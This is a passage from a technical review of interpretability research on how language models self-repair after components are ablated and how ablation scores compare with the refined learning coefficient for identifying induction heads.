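McGrath and colleagues warned that erasure is a problem for the unembedding score too. If later MLPs routinely undo part of what a layer writes, the layer's direct contribution to the logit is a poor summary of what it does. They also asked whether the layer that normally produces the output is responsible for it, or the one that would replace that layer, and suggested that the philosophical theory of actual causality might help.

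### Dropout and other explanations

Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, since a network that keeps losing random parts during training would benefit from spare ones. The suspicion was reasonable for GPT-2, which used a dropout rate of 10% (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*).

The Chinchilla model showed the hydra effect even though it was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole layers at random. McGrath and colleagues concluded that they had disproved the dropout hypothesis. Their counterexample does show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout may still have produced some of the backups in GPT-2 small or made them stronger. Testing this would require training the same model with and without dropout and comparing the repair.

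Liu and colleagues trained BERT models at different dropout rates and tried to overwrite facts in them, though they did not measure self-repair. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, and another worked equally well with or without it. They suggested that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to edit and presumably harder to damage. Dropout may instead reduce the corrections between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi were the two model families without these corrections, and Patrawala and colleagues thought dropout might be the reason.

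It is puzzling that a model trained without dropout can compensate for a missing layer. Nobody removes its layers in normal use, so parameters that protect against such a loss seem wasted. McGrath and colleagues proposed, as a conjecture, that the benefit comes during training. If gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, occasionally breaks a component, the result is a kind of "natural dropout", and other components that can compensate would be useful. They studied only the finished model, and did not check whether components break during training or whether repair appears afterwards. They also mentioned an alternative explanation, superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

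In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) later proposed that the effect comes from the training data. They observed that different parts of a text often give separate evidence about the same underlying fact, such as its topic. A model that learns to use each piece of evidence separately will have several components that point to the same answer, and can still reach that answer if it loses one. They trained small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequence with similar surface statistics, only one of which had a hidden variable linking all the segments of a sequence. When they ablated single heads, later layers compensated in the models trained on linked segments but hardly at all in the others.

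This explanation has better evidence than the other two, because the researchers varied the supposed cause and saw the effect appear. The evidence is weaker for the kind of ablation that McGrath and colleagues used. When whole layers were removed, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But in a second experiment, a larger model trained on text from an artificial grammar showed more compensation between layers than OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural language. A model trained on text without a hierarchy showed none. The accompanying theorem seems too strong, because it implies that removing one of two such components does not lower the correct token's score on average, whereas the Chinchilla model lost about 30% of the ablated layer's contribution even at the depths where it compensated most.

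### Whole layers, one model, one kind of prompt

Because the researchers ablated whole attention layers, they could not tell which heads in layer 20 responded, whether the same heads respond on other prompts, or what they detect in the residual stream. The 70% figure also cannot be applied to single heads. If layer 18 contains duplicate heads, for example, ablating the layer removes all of them at once. A layer may also contain heads with opposing effects, which its total contribution would hide. Rushing and Nanda later ablated heads one at a time and found no fixed percentage that describes their repair.

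All the measurements come from one model, which outside researchers cannot examine because DeepMind has not released it. This model is probably not an exception, because related effects appear in other networks. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports compensation in an image model that combines attention with a different type of layer. Its experiments also used disturbances that were as large as an ablation but unrelated to what the removed block had computed, and they showed that compensation depended on the block's content. McGrath and colleagues had no such control, so some of the response in their model could be a general reaction to an unusual input.

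The prompts are also a narrow sample. Each tests recall of one fact, the answer is usually a name or a common noun, and the measurement covers only a single token that the model already ranks first. Such prompts are especially well suited to erasure, because they nearly always produce a confident prediction for a late MLP to temper. The researchers asked how often the effect occurs across ordinary training text, and whether this depends on the length of the text.

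## Repair of single heads on ordinary text, and doubts about what it shows

The Chinchilla experiments removed whole attention layers from one unreleased model and tested it on short factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from six public models and tested them on ordinary text. They found self-repair in all six, but it varied so much between tokens that they thought a single explanation unlikely. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed a single explanation: later components already oppose the removed signal in the intact model, and ablation only lifts this opposition.

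### Single heads in six models

The six models were GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, Meta's Llama-7B, and the research models Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, whose names include their parameter counts. Rushing and Nanda ran the GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of The Pile, the large text collection used to train the Pythia models.

For each head and token, they recorded how much the head added directly to the logit of the actual next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, let everything after it react, and recorded the new logit. In the notation of the first section,

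$$\text{self-repair} = \text{TE} - \text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then DE is −0.5, TE is −0.2 and the self-repair is 0.3. A negative self-repair value for a helpful head means that later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda regarded this as breakage and did not study it.

Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens. The researchers therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, so most of their results describe heads at their most useful. When they averaged over every token in Pythia-1B, removing many of the heads still lowered performance by less than their direct effects would suggest.

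Many heads in the later layers of all six models showed some repair. It was usually incomplete, and the amount differed between heads in the same layer and between tokens for the same head. In Pythia-410M, heads 22.11 and 20.6 were repaired on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed. In the latter case, removing the head raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. For head 20.14, which also had large direct effects, there was no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. Results were therefore noisy even for single heads, although the researchers had suspected that similar noise in the Chinchilla results came from removing too much at once.

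Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed repair, which was hard to reconcile with the idea of other components compensating. In Pythia models, the heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so only the final rescaling comes after a last-layer head.

### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

This rescaling step, called LayerNorm, divides the residual stream by its size $\sigma$ before the unembedding. Suppose that ablating a last-layer head changes the size from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, and let $Y$ be the correct token's original logit. Rushing and Nanda showed that

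$$\text{TE} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\,Y + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\text{DE}$$

The output of a head that strongly supports the prediction tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream. Removing that output makes the stream's norm smaller, so normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges what is left.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and $\sigma$ is 2% larger than $\sigma'$. The first term is then +0.30 and the second −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, which looks like 58% repair, although no other component has changed its output.

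However, rescaling enlarges the wrong tokens' logits too. If the closest rival has a logit of 13 and the head does not affect it, the gap between the two tokens falls from 2 to 1.53, compared with 1.50 without rescaling. Rescaling restores only 0.03 of the 0.50 lost from the gap, compared with 0.29 of the 0.50 lost from the correct token's logit. It should therefore matter much less in experiments that measure the difference between two logits. This is consistent with *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), which ablated up to hundreds of heads in GPT-2 XL and found that rescaling never restored more than 0.21 of the logit difference between two names.

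The choice of ablation also matters. On the tokens where head 11.2 of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, resample ablation shrank the residual stream 91% of the time, mean ablation 99% and zero ablation every time. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that rescaling contributes around 30%. They measured this as a share of the head's direct effect, but also described it as a share of the repair. The raw ratios were too extreme to average, so they capped each token's share between 0 and 100%. They noted that the result may partly mean that rescaling exceeded the whole direct effect in about 30% of cases. Restricting the data to each head's best 2% of tokens probably also inflates the estimate, because other components are most likely to agree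 with the head on those tokens.

### Neurons that subtract less

The earlier work on the Chinchilla model found late MLPs that partly erase a prediction and erase less of it after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced this behaviour to individual neurons, the units that make up an MLP. They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, took the tokens on which the last MLP repaired the most, and picked out the neuron that repaired the most on each. Typically, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, which they called anti-erasure. The MLP as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so the neuron had been offsetting part of the increase from the rest of the layer.

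When the researchers ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the top repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But they chose these neurons after the fact, by sorting them. Many neurons shift a little in both directions after an ablation, so the largest increases can add up to more than the layer's total repair. They estimated that about 40% of the neurons made small changes that mostly cancelled out.

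The repairing neurons also changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. It would therefore be hard to correct an ablation score by freezing a fixed list of erasing neurons.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda offered a speculative explanation for why models self-repair, which they called the iterative inference hypothesis. A transformer may build up its prediction gradually, with each layer reducing the error left by earlier layers. Heads in several layers may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The first of these heads to receive the signal that a name is needed copies it, and its output also signals to later heads that the name has been copied. If a researcher ablates that head, the second signal is missing and a later head copies the name instead.

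The backup heads in GPT-2 small provide some support for these doubts. They were identified in the indirect object identification task, but on other text they copy names in the intact model, so they do not copy names only when other heads are ablated. They also start copying names in the original task when researchers give them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

In a further test, the researchers added a head's own output to its input and ran it again. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, in proportion to how much they had added, as the hypothesis predicts for a head whose job is already done. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two. The results are weak evidence for the hypothesis because it doesn't predict which heads should behave in which way.

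It also fits some heads poorly. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that previous-token heads and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, were not repaired. They suggested that such basic functions may have dedicated heads.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models and measured how much this reduced the benefit of seeing a random block of tokens a second time. The loss ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2 large to 63.7% in another model. Self-repair could explain the low figure, but GPT-2 large has 720 heads, and others may already have been continuing the sequence before the ablation.

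In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the researchers also ablated the rest of a larger group of heads. The loss from ablating the five heads plus the loss from ablating the rest came to well over the loss from ablating the whole group. If the two parts backed each other up, the sum would be smaller than the loss for the whole group, because ablating either part would do little damage while the other was still in place.

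### States the model never meets

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models had a dedicated mechanism for coping with damage. The rescaling result made them more cautious, because it follows from the arithmetic of LayerNorm and requires no such mechanism. An ablated model contains a combination of internal values that perhaps no input could produce and that it was never trained to handle. They thought many cases of self-repair might be uninteresting side effects of these unusual values. To limit the problem, they advised against zero ablation and suggested holding the LayerNorm factor fixed or changing only selected paths between components.

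Patrawala and colleagues faced the same difficulty in studying how neighbouring layers correct each other. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output stopped opposing that contribution and, especially early in the network, pointed in the same direction. This looks like self-repair, but they warned that ordinary text does not produce such extreme changes.

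The objection is strong for rescaling but weaker for anti-erasure. Anti-erasure neurons lower the correct token's logit on ordinary text even when nothing is ablated, so only the size of their response to an ablation could be an artefact. Researchers could check this by weakening the signal in small steps and seeing whether the response grows smoothly or appears suddenly.

### Ablation as a dose

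Ahmad and colleagues did this with their pairs of true and false statements, by varying the activation of the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, which they called the core. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the statement being tested, $a'$ its activation on the other statement, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

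As before, +1 is the intact signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the other statement's signal.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false one. Setting it to 2, the midpoint, removes the signal. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is 2 below the midpoint. That is a "false" signal twice as strong as the one the false statement produces, which is 1 below.

The other standard methods also give uneven doses. The dose from mean ablation averages close to 0 over a balanced set of statements, but its magnitude reached 5.1 for some pairs. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating name mover 9.6 gave a dose outside −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for 9.9. When the replacement comes from a random prompt of the same task, about half of the draws have the same truth value as the original and remove almost nothing, while the other half reverse the signal, so an average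 over draws mixes two different experiments.

At each dose, the researchers measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it would take on the other statement, in a model disturbed in the same way, and recorded how much of the preference for the correct verdict disappeared. For most components, this contribution $E$ followed a line:

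$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $b$ is the contribution when the core carries no signal and $\gamma$ is the slope. A component with a negative slope contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues called it a counterweight. They used the term relay for a component with a positive slope, which passes the signal on. Of the 68 components that responded, the 52 already mentioned were counterweights and the other 16 were relays.

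The researchers saw no sudden, switch-like jumps. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained between 65 and 91% of the variation at the half doses, depending on the model. But the responses were not perfectly straight. Joining neighbouring measurements predicted the half doses with about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error, and the responses levelled off beyond −1. The evidence therefore supports a smooth, roughly proportional response, but it is less certain that the response is exactly linear.

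Later components also tended to respond more strongly, with a steeper slope, when a core neuron's output aligned more closely with the weights through which they read the residual stream. The rank correlations were 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the same alignment predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it may reflect general importance rather than the slope in particular.

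### Counterweights that are also backups

A negative slope is not enough to determine whether a component is a backup. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit. The table shows the combined contribution of the head and one later component for three ways the later component might respond.

| What the later component does | Head intact | Head at half strength | Head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 0.7 of whatever the head adds | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
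| Adds 0.7 of whatever is missing | 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Adds 0.7 only if the head is completely gone | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The head's ablation score is 0.3 in every row. Halving the head's output reveals the switch in the last row, because the loss is then 0.5 instead of 0.15. Halving does not distinguish the first two rows, which have the same slope and differ only in the constant $b$. In both of these rows the later component is a counterweight by the definition above, but in the second row it is also a backup that takes over gradually.

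Both kinds appear in the results of Ahmad and colleagues. Their strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B, neuron 13033 of layer 27, lowered the preference for the correct verdict on true statements by 2.9 in the intact model. At a dose of 0 it still lowered that preference by about 1.8, and at −1 by 0.5. It supported the correct verdict only when the researchers pushed the core further, to −3. By then the core was strongly signalling the wrong verdict, so a neuron that opposes the core would favour the right one. The counterweights they featured in the other three models also still opposed the correct verdict at a dose of 0, so none of the four takes over when the signal is only removed.

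By contrast, neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral-7B contributes almost nothing until the core signal weakens and then supports the correct verdict, which is what researchers normally mean by a backup. Its fitted line gives a contribution of 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 when the core signal is gone. The backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy "Mary" are probably the same kind of backup, because they add a little while the name movers are working and more when the name movers stop working.

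### How much of the earlier evidence changes

For erasing neurons and copy-suppressing heads, the dose account mostly confirms earlier research, which had already described these components as opposing the prediction before any ablation. It also explains an odd case in GPT-2 small. Negative head 11.10 did not respond linearly when the researchers varied the signal from the two name movers in layer 9. When they varied negative head 10.7 together with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became almost linear and its slope nearly quadrupled, because 10.7 had been masking most of the response.

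The account changes more for the backup heads, whose response now looks gradual. However, a component with almost no coupling to the signal in the intact model could still activate only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, and their experiments do not rule it out.

Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation is too strong. They attributed at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling, but they had swapped or reversed signals, which need not shrink the residual stream. They accepted that rescaling contributes when a researcher deletes a component, so self-repair in ordinary ablation studies has at least two causes. They also did not test the noisy single-head results directly. A dose requires two prompts with opposite answers, and most tokens in ordinary text have no natural opposite. Uneven doses could explain part of the noise Rushing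 and Nanda found, but nobody has shown that they do.

Gupta and colleagues tried to measure how much of the repair comes from released opposition. They used the same kind of name task and ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name. If $D$ is the contribution lost with those heads, the remaining damage is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $R$ is the change in the copy-suppressing heads, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of rescaling. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from the copy-suppressing heads, 0.51 from the other components, and 0.14 from rescaling.

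Copy suppression is therefore only part of the explanation. Takeover does not necessarily explain the rest, because the term $B$ includes any neuron that subtracts less than before, which makes anti-erasure count as a backup response.

A second experiment gives firmer evidence that the later heads' responses protect the output, whether or not they should be called repair. In six Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding the most responsive later heads at their normal outputs. This increased the damage in every model. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, it rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits.

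Self-repair depended strongly on model size. When the ablated heads had been contributing 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M restored 0.55, so it did slightly better without them. Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12. Ablation could remove far more suppression in the smaller model, because copy-suppressing heads reduced the correct name's lead by 1.1 logits when that model was intact, compared with 0.2 in the larger one. Most studies of self-repair have used small models and may have overstated how much it distorts ablation scores in large ones.

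### Low scores without active compensation

Rushing and Nanda's basic finding holds whether or not any of these explanations is right. In all six of their models, removing a head often reduces performance by less than the head's direct effect, and the difference varies between heads and tokens. Whether the resulting low score is misleading depends on how a researcher interprets it.

With partial erasure, as in the first row of the table, the score fairly measures the head's net contribution, but a small score does not show that the head is idle. The head may be producing a strong signal that later components trim, and the trimming can be useful, as with copy suppression on ordinary text. Patrawala and colleagues found that where one layer corrected the previous one, it cancelled some parts of the earlier layer's output almost completely and reinforced others. A head could therefore have a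 small overall score because one large contribution survives on some inputs and disappears on others.

If the later component supplies what is missing, as in the second row, the score understates the head's contribution even though no component switches on. A score can also be low without any component compensating, either because the replacement left most of the signal in place or because the researcher measured a single logit that rescaling had raised.

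Rushing and Nanda thought the practical harm to circuit discovery was limited. A search for a circuit only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and these stay near the top even when their scores are too low. The risk of being misled is greatest for borderline heads, especially when repair differs between them. Pythia-410M is a more serious exception, because the ablation score of its main name-retrieving heads had the wrong sign.

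The table also shows how much gradual compensation can affect developmental measures. If a small change in a head's weights reduces its output by 1%, the logit falls by 0.003 instead of 0.01 under either gradual response, so compensation removes 70% of the effect, as it does in a full ablation.

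## Two induction heads that the learning coefficient separates better than ablation

The clearest documented disagreement between a developmental measure and ablation involves head 1.6, an induction head in the last layer of a small model. Its ablation scores are hard to tell apart from those of heads that do something else, but the refined learning coefficient groups it with the model's other induction head. Self-repair can't explain the difference, because it needs a later component that can react to the ablated head's absence, and there is none after the last layer.

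The comparison comes from the paper in which Wang and colleagues at the research organisation Timaeus introduced the refined learning coefficient. A different team mapped the name circuit in GPT-2 small.

### The model and its heads

The researchers trained a transformer with two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters on a filtered part of The Pile. Two layers are enough for an induction circuit. A previous-token head in layer 0 marks each token with the one before it, so in the sequence A B, B is marked as following A. When A appears again, an induction head in layer 1 uses that mark to attend to B and predicts B.

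They sorted the 16 heads into four types:

| Type | Heads | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.1, 0.4 | attend to the token before |
| Current-token | 0.5 | attends almost entirely to its own position |
| Multigram | 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 to 1.5 | predict memorised sequences, some with gaps, such as "prevent ... from"; some also close brackets and quotation marks |
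| Induction | 1.6, 1.7 | continue repeated sequences |

The sorting relied partly on ablation. The researchers mean-ablated each head, found the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checked which kind of pattern each token completed. For head 1.6, most of these tokens continued repeated sequences. Researchers can therefore learn what 1.6 does from the tokens that ablation affects most. The disagreement is about the ablation score, which averages over all tokens, and how it changes during training.

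### A volume that shrinks with the loss

Let $v$ be the weights of one head, $v^*$ their trained values, and $u^*$ all the other weights in the model, which stay fixed. Let $\text{vol}(t)$ be the volume of settings of $v$ near $v^*$ whose loss is within $t$ of the trained loss. The refined learning coefficient of the head is

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)}$$

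(This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the dose in the previous section.) If the volume shrinks in proportion to $t^{\lambda}$, halving $t$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, and the formula returns the exponent $\lambda$.

If a single weight $w$ has a trained value of zero and the loss rises as $w^2$, the values of $w$ that keep the loss within $t$ of its minimum run from $-\sqrt{t}$ to $\sqrt{t}$, so the volume grows as $t^{1/2}$ and the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss rises as $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, the coefficient is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on $w$, the coefficient is 0. For weights that affect the loss independently, the coefficients add. The coefficient is thus a kind of count of the directions in which the loss constrains the head. Wang and colleagues also interpret it as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that come twice as close to the best loss.

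The learning coefficient therefore measures a head's complexity rather than its importance. In layer 1, heads that had memorised many multigrams had high coefficients, while the induction heads, which follow one simple rule, had low ones. A head whose weights did not affect the loss would have a coefficient of zero, so a low value could mean either that a head is simple or that it does nothing. But a head that contributes nothing can still have a positive coefficient if most changes to its weights would make it interfere with the rest of the model. Because a single value is weak evidence of whether a head is useful, the researchers relied on the shape of each head's curve over training.

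### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure such a volume directly, since each head in this model has about 33,000 weights. Wang and colleagues instead drew samples of $v$ from the distribution

$$p(v) \propto \exp\Big\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(u^*, v) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|v - v^*\|^2\Big\}$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ pieces of text, $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling avoids high loss, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly it stays near the trained weights. The estimate is the average rise in loss over the samples, multiplied by $n\beta$:

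$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(u^*, v)\big] - \ell_n(u^*, v^*)\Big)$$

To draw the samples, they started from the trained model and repeatedly moved the head's weights a small step down the gradient of the loss, pulled them slightly back towards $v^*$ and added random noise. They discarded the part of each update that would have changed any other weight. They ran this procedure four times for 200 steps each, with $n\beta = 30$ and $\kappa = 200$. To measure a head on a different kind of text, such as code, they used that text for both the updates and the loss.

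The quadratic case shows why this works and what can go wrong. If the loss in one direction is $\frac{a}{2}w^2$, the estimate for that direction comes out as

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\,a}{n\beta\,a + \kappa}$$

Without the pull towards $v^*$, this equals the correct value, 1/2. With the settings above, a direction with curvature $a = 6.7$ contributes only half of that, and flatter directions contribute less. The estimates for single heads were in the tens, whereas the coefficient would be about 16,000 if the loss curved strongly in every direction.

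The result therefore depends on the settings as well as the model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) used $n\beta = 1.77$ and $\kappa = 0.012$ for single heads, so its values are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) used a different sampler, which adapts the step size. The theory also assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues did not guarantee the exact values, but they expected the order of the heads to be right.

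### Where the measures disagree

The researchers estimated the learning coefficient of every head throughout training and clustered the curves with four algorithms. With two groups in layer 1, three of the algorithms separated heads 1.6 and 1.7 from the other six. The fourth grouped them with 1.3 and 1.5, two heads that close brackets and similar pairs. With three groups, all four algorithms put 1.6 and 1.7 in a group of their own.

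In an appendix, they compared these curves with ablation scores over the same training run, using zero, mean and resample ablation. Four heads illustrate the differences:

| Head | Coefficient over training | Ablation score over training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7, induction | distinct from the multigram heads | distinct, with a clear rise as induction develops |
| 1.6, induction | distinct, and similar to 1.7 | less distinct, though its shape differs from the multigram heads |
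| 0.5, current-token | distinct | distinct but less so, and clearest with resample ablation |
| 0.0, multigram | similar to other multigram heads, but larger | far higher than other multigram heads until late in training |

Ablation did better on head 0.0. About a sixth of the way through training, this head spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, and it also predicted "ago" after phrases like "one year". By the end it had mostly stopped attending to spaces, and head 1.0 had taken over "ago". The ablation scores show more clearly that 0.0 was unusual, and the coefficient shows more clearly that it ended up as an ordinary multigram head. (The paper is inconsistent about how the algorithms grouped 0.0. Its text puts the head with the previous-token and current-token heads, but its plots list it with the multigram heads.)

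The two measures disagree about 1.6 less than it may seem. Wang and colleagues reported only that the head's ablation curve is harder to recognise, not that ablating it has no effect. At the end of training, resample ablation and the coefficient ranked the heads in nearly the same order. Since the induction heads have low coefficients, both measures presumably place them near the bottom of layer 1. The coefficient distinguishes 1.6 by how it changes during training, and its final value alone would not have marked the head as important.

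The comparison also gave the coefficient an advantage. The clustering used each head's curve on code as well as on the training data, and head 1.6 behaves unusually on code. The researchers reported no ablation scores for code and didn't cluster the ablation curves, which they seem to have compared by eye. They also chose the number of clusters by eye, and each layer had only eight curves.

A third measure, the Hessian trace, also didn't clearly separate head 1.6 from the multigram heads, though head 1.7 stood out because its trace peaked later. The trace sums the second derivatives of the loss with respect to a head's weights, so like the learning coefficient it leaves the head in place. Noise in the traces may be the whole reason 1.6 was hard to separate. Still, if 1.6 is hard to classify even with a measure that removes nothing, removing the head can't be the only source of the difficulty.

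### A later start and a leaning towards code

On the training data, the two induction heads had almost identical learning coefficients at the end of training. On code from GitHub, head 1.6 had a clearly higher coefficient than head 1.7, and the multigram heads had lower coefficients than on the training data. Wang and colleagues had expected the general pattern, because code repeats variable names and syntax but contains fewer of the phrases that multigram heads memorise. The gap between the two induction heads led them to predict that 1.6 specialises in the kind of repetition found in code.

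They checked this with ablation. Removing 1.6 most hurt the model on tokens that tended to involve punctuation and special characters, while the tokens that depended on 1.7 looked more like natural language. The examples support the prediction, although the researchers inspected only a selection and did not count how often each kind occurred.

The curves on code also suggested that the heads develop at different times, since the coefficient for head 1.6 peaked several thousand steps after the one for head 1.7. To test this, they used the in-context learning score, which is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th. A more negative score means the model gains more from the additional context. At each checkpoint, they mean-ablated one induction head and computed the score for the rest of the model.

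With head 1.7 ablated, the score dropped around when the learning coefficient of head 1.6 peaked. With head 1.6 ablated, the score dropped earlier, around when the coefficient of head 1.7 peaked. The joint coefficient, computed by varying the weights of both heads together, had its turning point at the end of the score's drop in the intact model.

This is good evidence that 1.6 contributes independently, since the model learned to make better use of context even without 1.7. It also shows that ablation can track 1.6 quite well when 1.7 is absent. It does not show how much 1.6 adds while 1.7 is present, which is what an ordinary ablation score measures.

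### What could hide head 1.6

No head or neuron comes after layer 1, and heads in the same layer do not receive one another's output. So when head 1.6 is ablated, no other head or neuron can take over its role or erase less in response. That leaves three ways its ablation score could understate what it does.

The final rescaling is the weakest candidate, because it restores little of the gap between competing tokens and affects 1.7 in the same way.

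Head 1.7 may also duplicate part of the work. Since it stands out in the ablation scores and 1.6 does not, duplication would have to hide one head more than the other. This can happen if one is stronger. Suppose that the correct token has one serious rival, and that 1.7 adds 5 to its lead and 1.6 adds 2:

| Heads present | Lead over the rival | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.7 | 7 | 0.001 |
| 1.7 only | 5 | 0.007 |
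| 1.6 only | 2 | 0.127 |
| neither | 0 | 0.693 |

Ablating head 1.6 raises the loss by 0.006, and ablating head 1.7 raises it by 0.126. Head 1.7 contributes two and a half times as much to the lead as head 1.6, but its ablation score is more than 20 times as high. A model with 3 million parameters rarely makes predictions with this much confidence, so the real effect is probably smaller.

The remaining possible explanation is averaging. If head 1.6 matters mainly for punctuation and code-like repetition, its ablation score will be small because most of the text contains little of either. For example, a loss increase of 0.5 on 2% of tokens adds only 0.01 to the score. But the coefficient on the training data also averages over this text, so averaging alone does not explain why the two measures differ. They may differ because the sampling includes weights that make the head attend to the wrong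 tokens, which can do damage even where the head normally adds little. The coefficient would then distinguish 1.6 partly by how much it could interfere under those weights.

The more the two heads divide the text between them, the less they duplicate each other, so a stronger case for averaging is a weaker case for duplication. Two simple measurements would help separate the explanations, but Wang and colleagues reported neither. If averaging is responsible, the ablation score of 1.6 should be much clearer when measured on code alone. If duplication is responsible, ablating both heads should raise the loss by more than the sum of the two separate ablations.

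### Redundant induction heads in a synthetic task

A similar model provides direct evidence that ablating an induction head can have almost no effect when other heads duplicate its function. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on a task that requires induction. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the right answer is 0. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the model has to look them up in the context.

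The trained model was 99.99% accurate, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved at least somewhat like induction heads. Ablating the strongest head lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 percentage points, and ablating any of the others made almost no difference.

The researchers then switched off all the second-layer heads except one. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and one of the weaker heads reached 75%. Guessing between the two labels in the sequence would give 50%. The seven weaker heads together also reached about 98%. When the researchers switched heads on one after another, the loss fell with each addition.

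As with 1.6, no later component could have reacted to these ablations, so redundancy was enough to bring the scores close to zero. Singh and colleagues warned that researchers who rely only on ablation may wrongly conclude that some components do not perform a function.

Keeping only one head at a time has the opposite bias, because each head's score includes everything it can do alone. The strongest head alone raises accuracy 48 points above guessing, and the other seven together also raise it 48 points, but the whole model raises it only 50. Accuracy also exaggerates the redundancy, because a weaker head can increase the probability of an answer that is already right without changing the accuracy. The effect on the loss is better to compare with the learning coefficient, but Singh and colleagues did not estimate learning coefficients.

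They also asked why the model had developed so many induction heads, since the redundancy arose without dropout. When they trained models with only one active head in the second layer, each head they tried could learn the task, but more slowly. This matters for developmental measures because a head can speed up learning and show a clear course of development even if the finished model performs almost as well without it.

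Another possibility was that later heads specialise in the errors of earlier ones. The evidence was mixed. The strongest head, working alone, got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. Another head was right on only 56% of these, compared with 65% overall, so the two apparently tended to fail on the same sequences. But when the researchers gave each head perfect attention and looked only at copying, two heads that formed later made almost no errors on the two labels that the strongest head copied worst. Head 1.6 of the language model, which also forms second and tends to specialise in different text, would fit this explanation, but nobody has tested whether it handles what the first head gets wrong.

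### Training runs with a single induction head

Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way but from different random starting points. Two of the four runs produced a pair of induction heads, and the other two produced only one each. If head 1.6 is hard to recognise in the ablation scores because head 1.7 can do the same job, the only induction head in a run should stand out in those scores, while the weaker head in the other paired run should be as hard to recognise as 1.6. If a lone induction head is just as hard to recognise, duplication is probably not the reason.

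The researchers published coefficient curves for these runs but no ablation scores for comparison. They applied the clusters from the first run to the new models without refitting. With two clusters in layer 1, this identified exactly the induction heads in all three runs, which were one head in each of two runs and both heads in the third. The coefficient can therefore identify an induction head whether or not the model has a second one.

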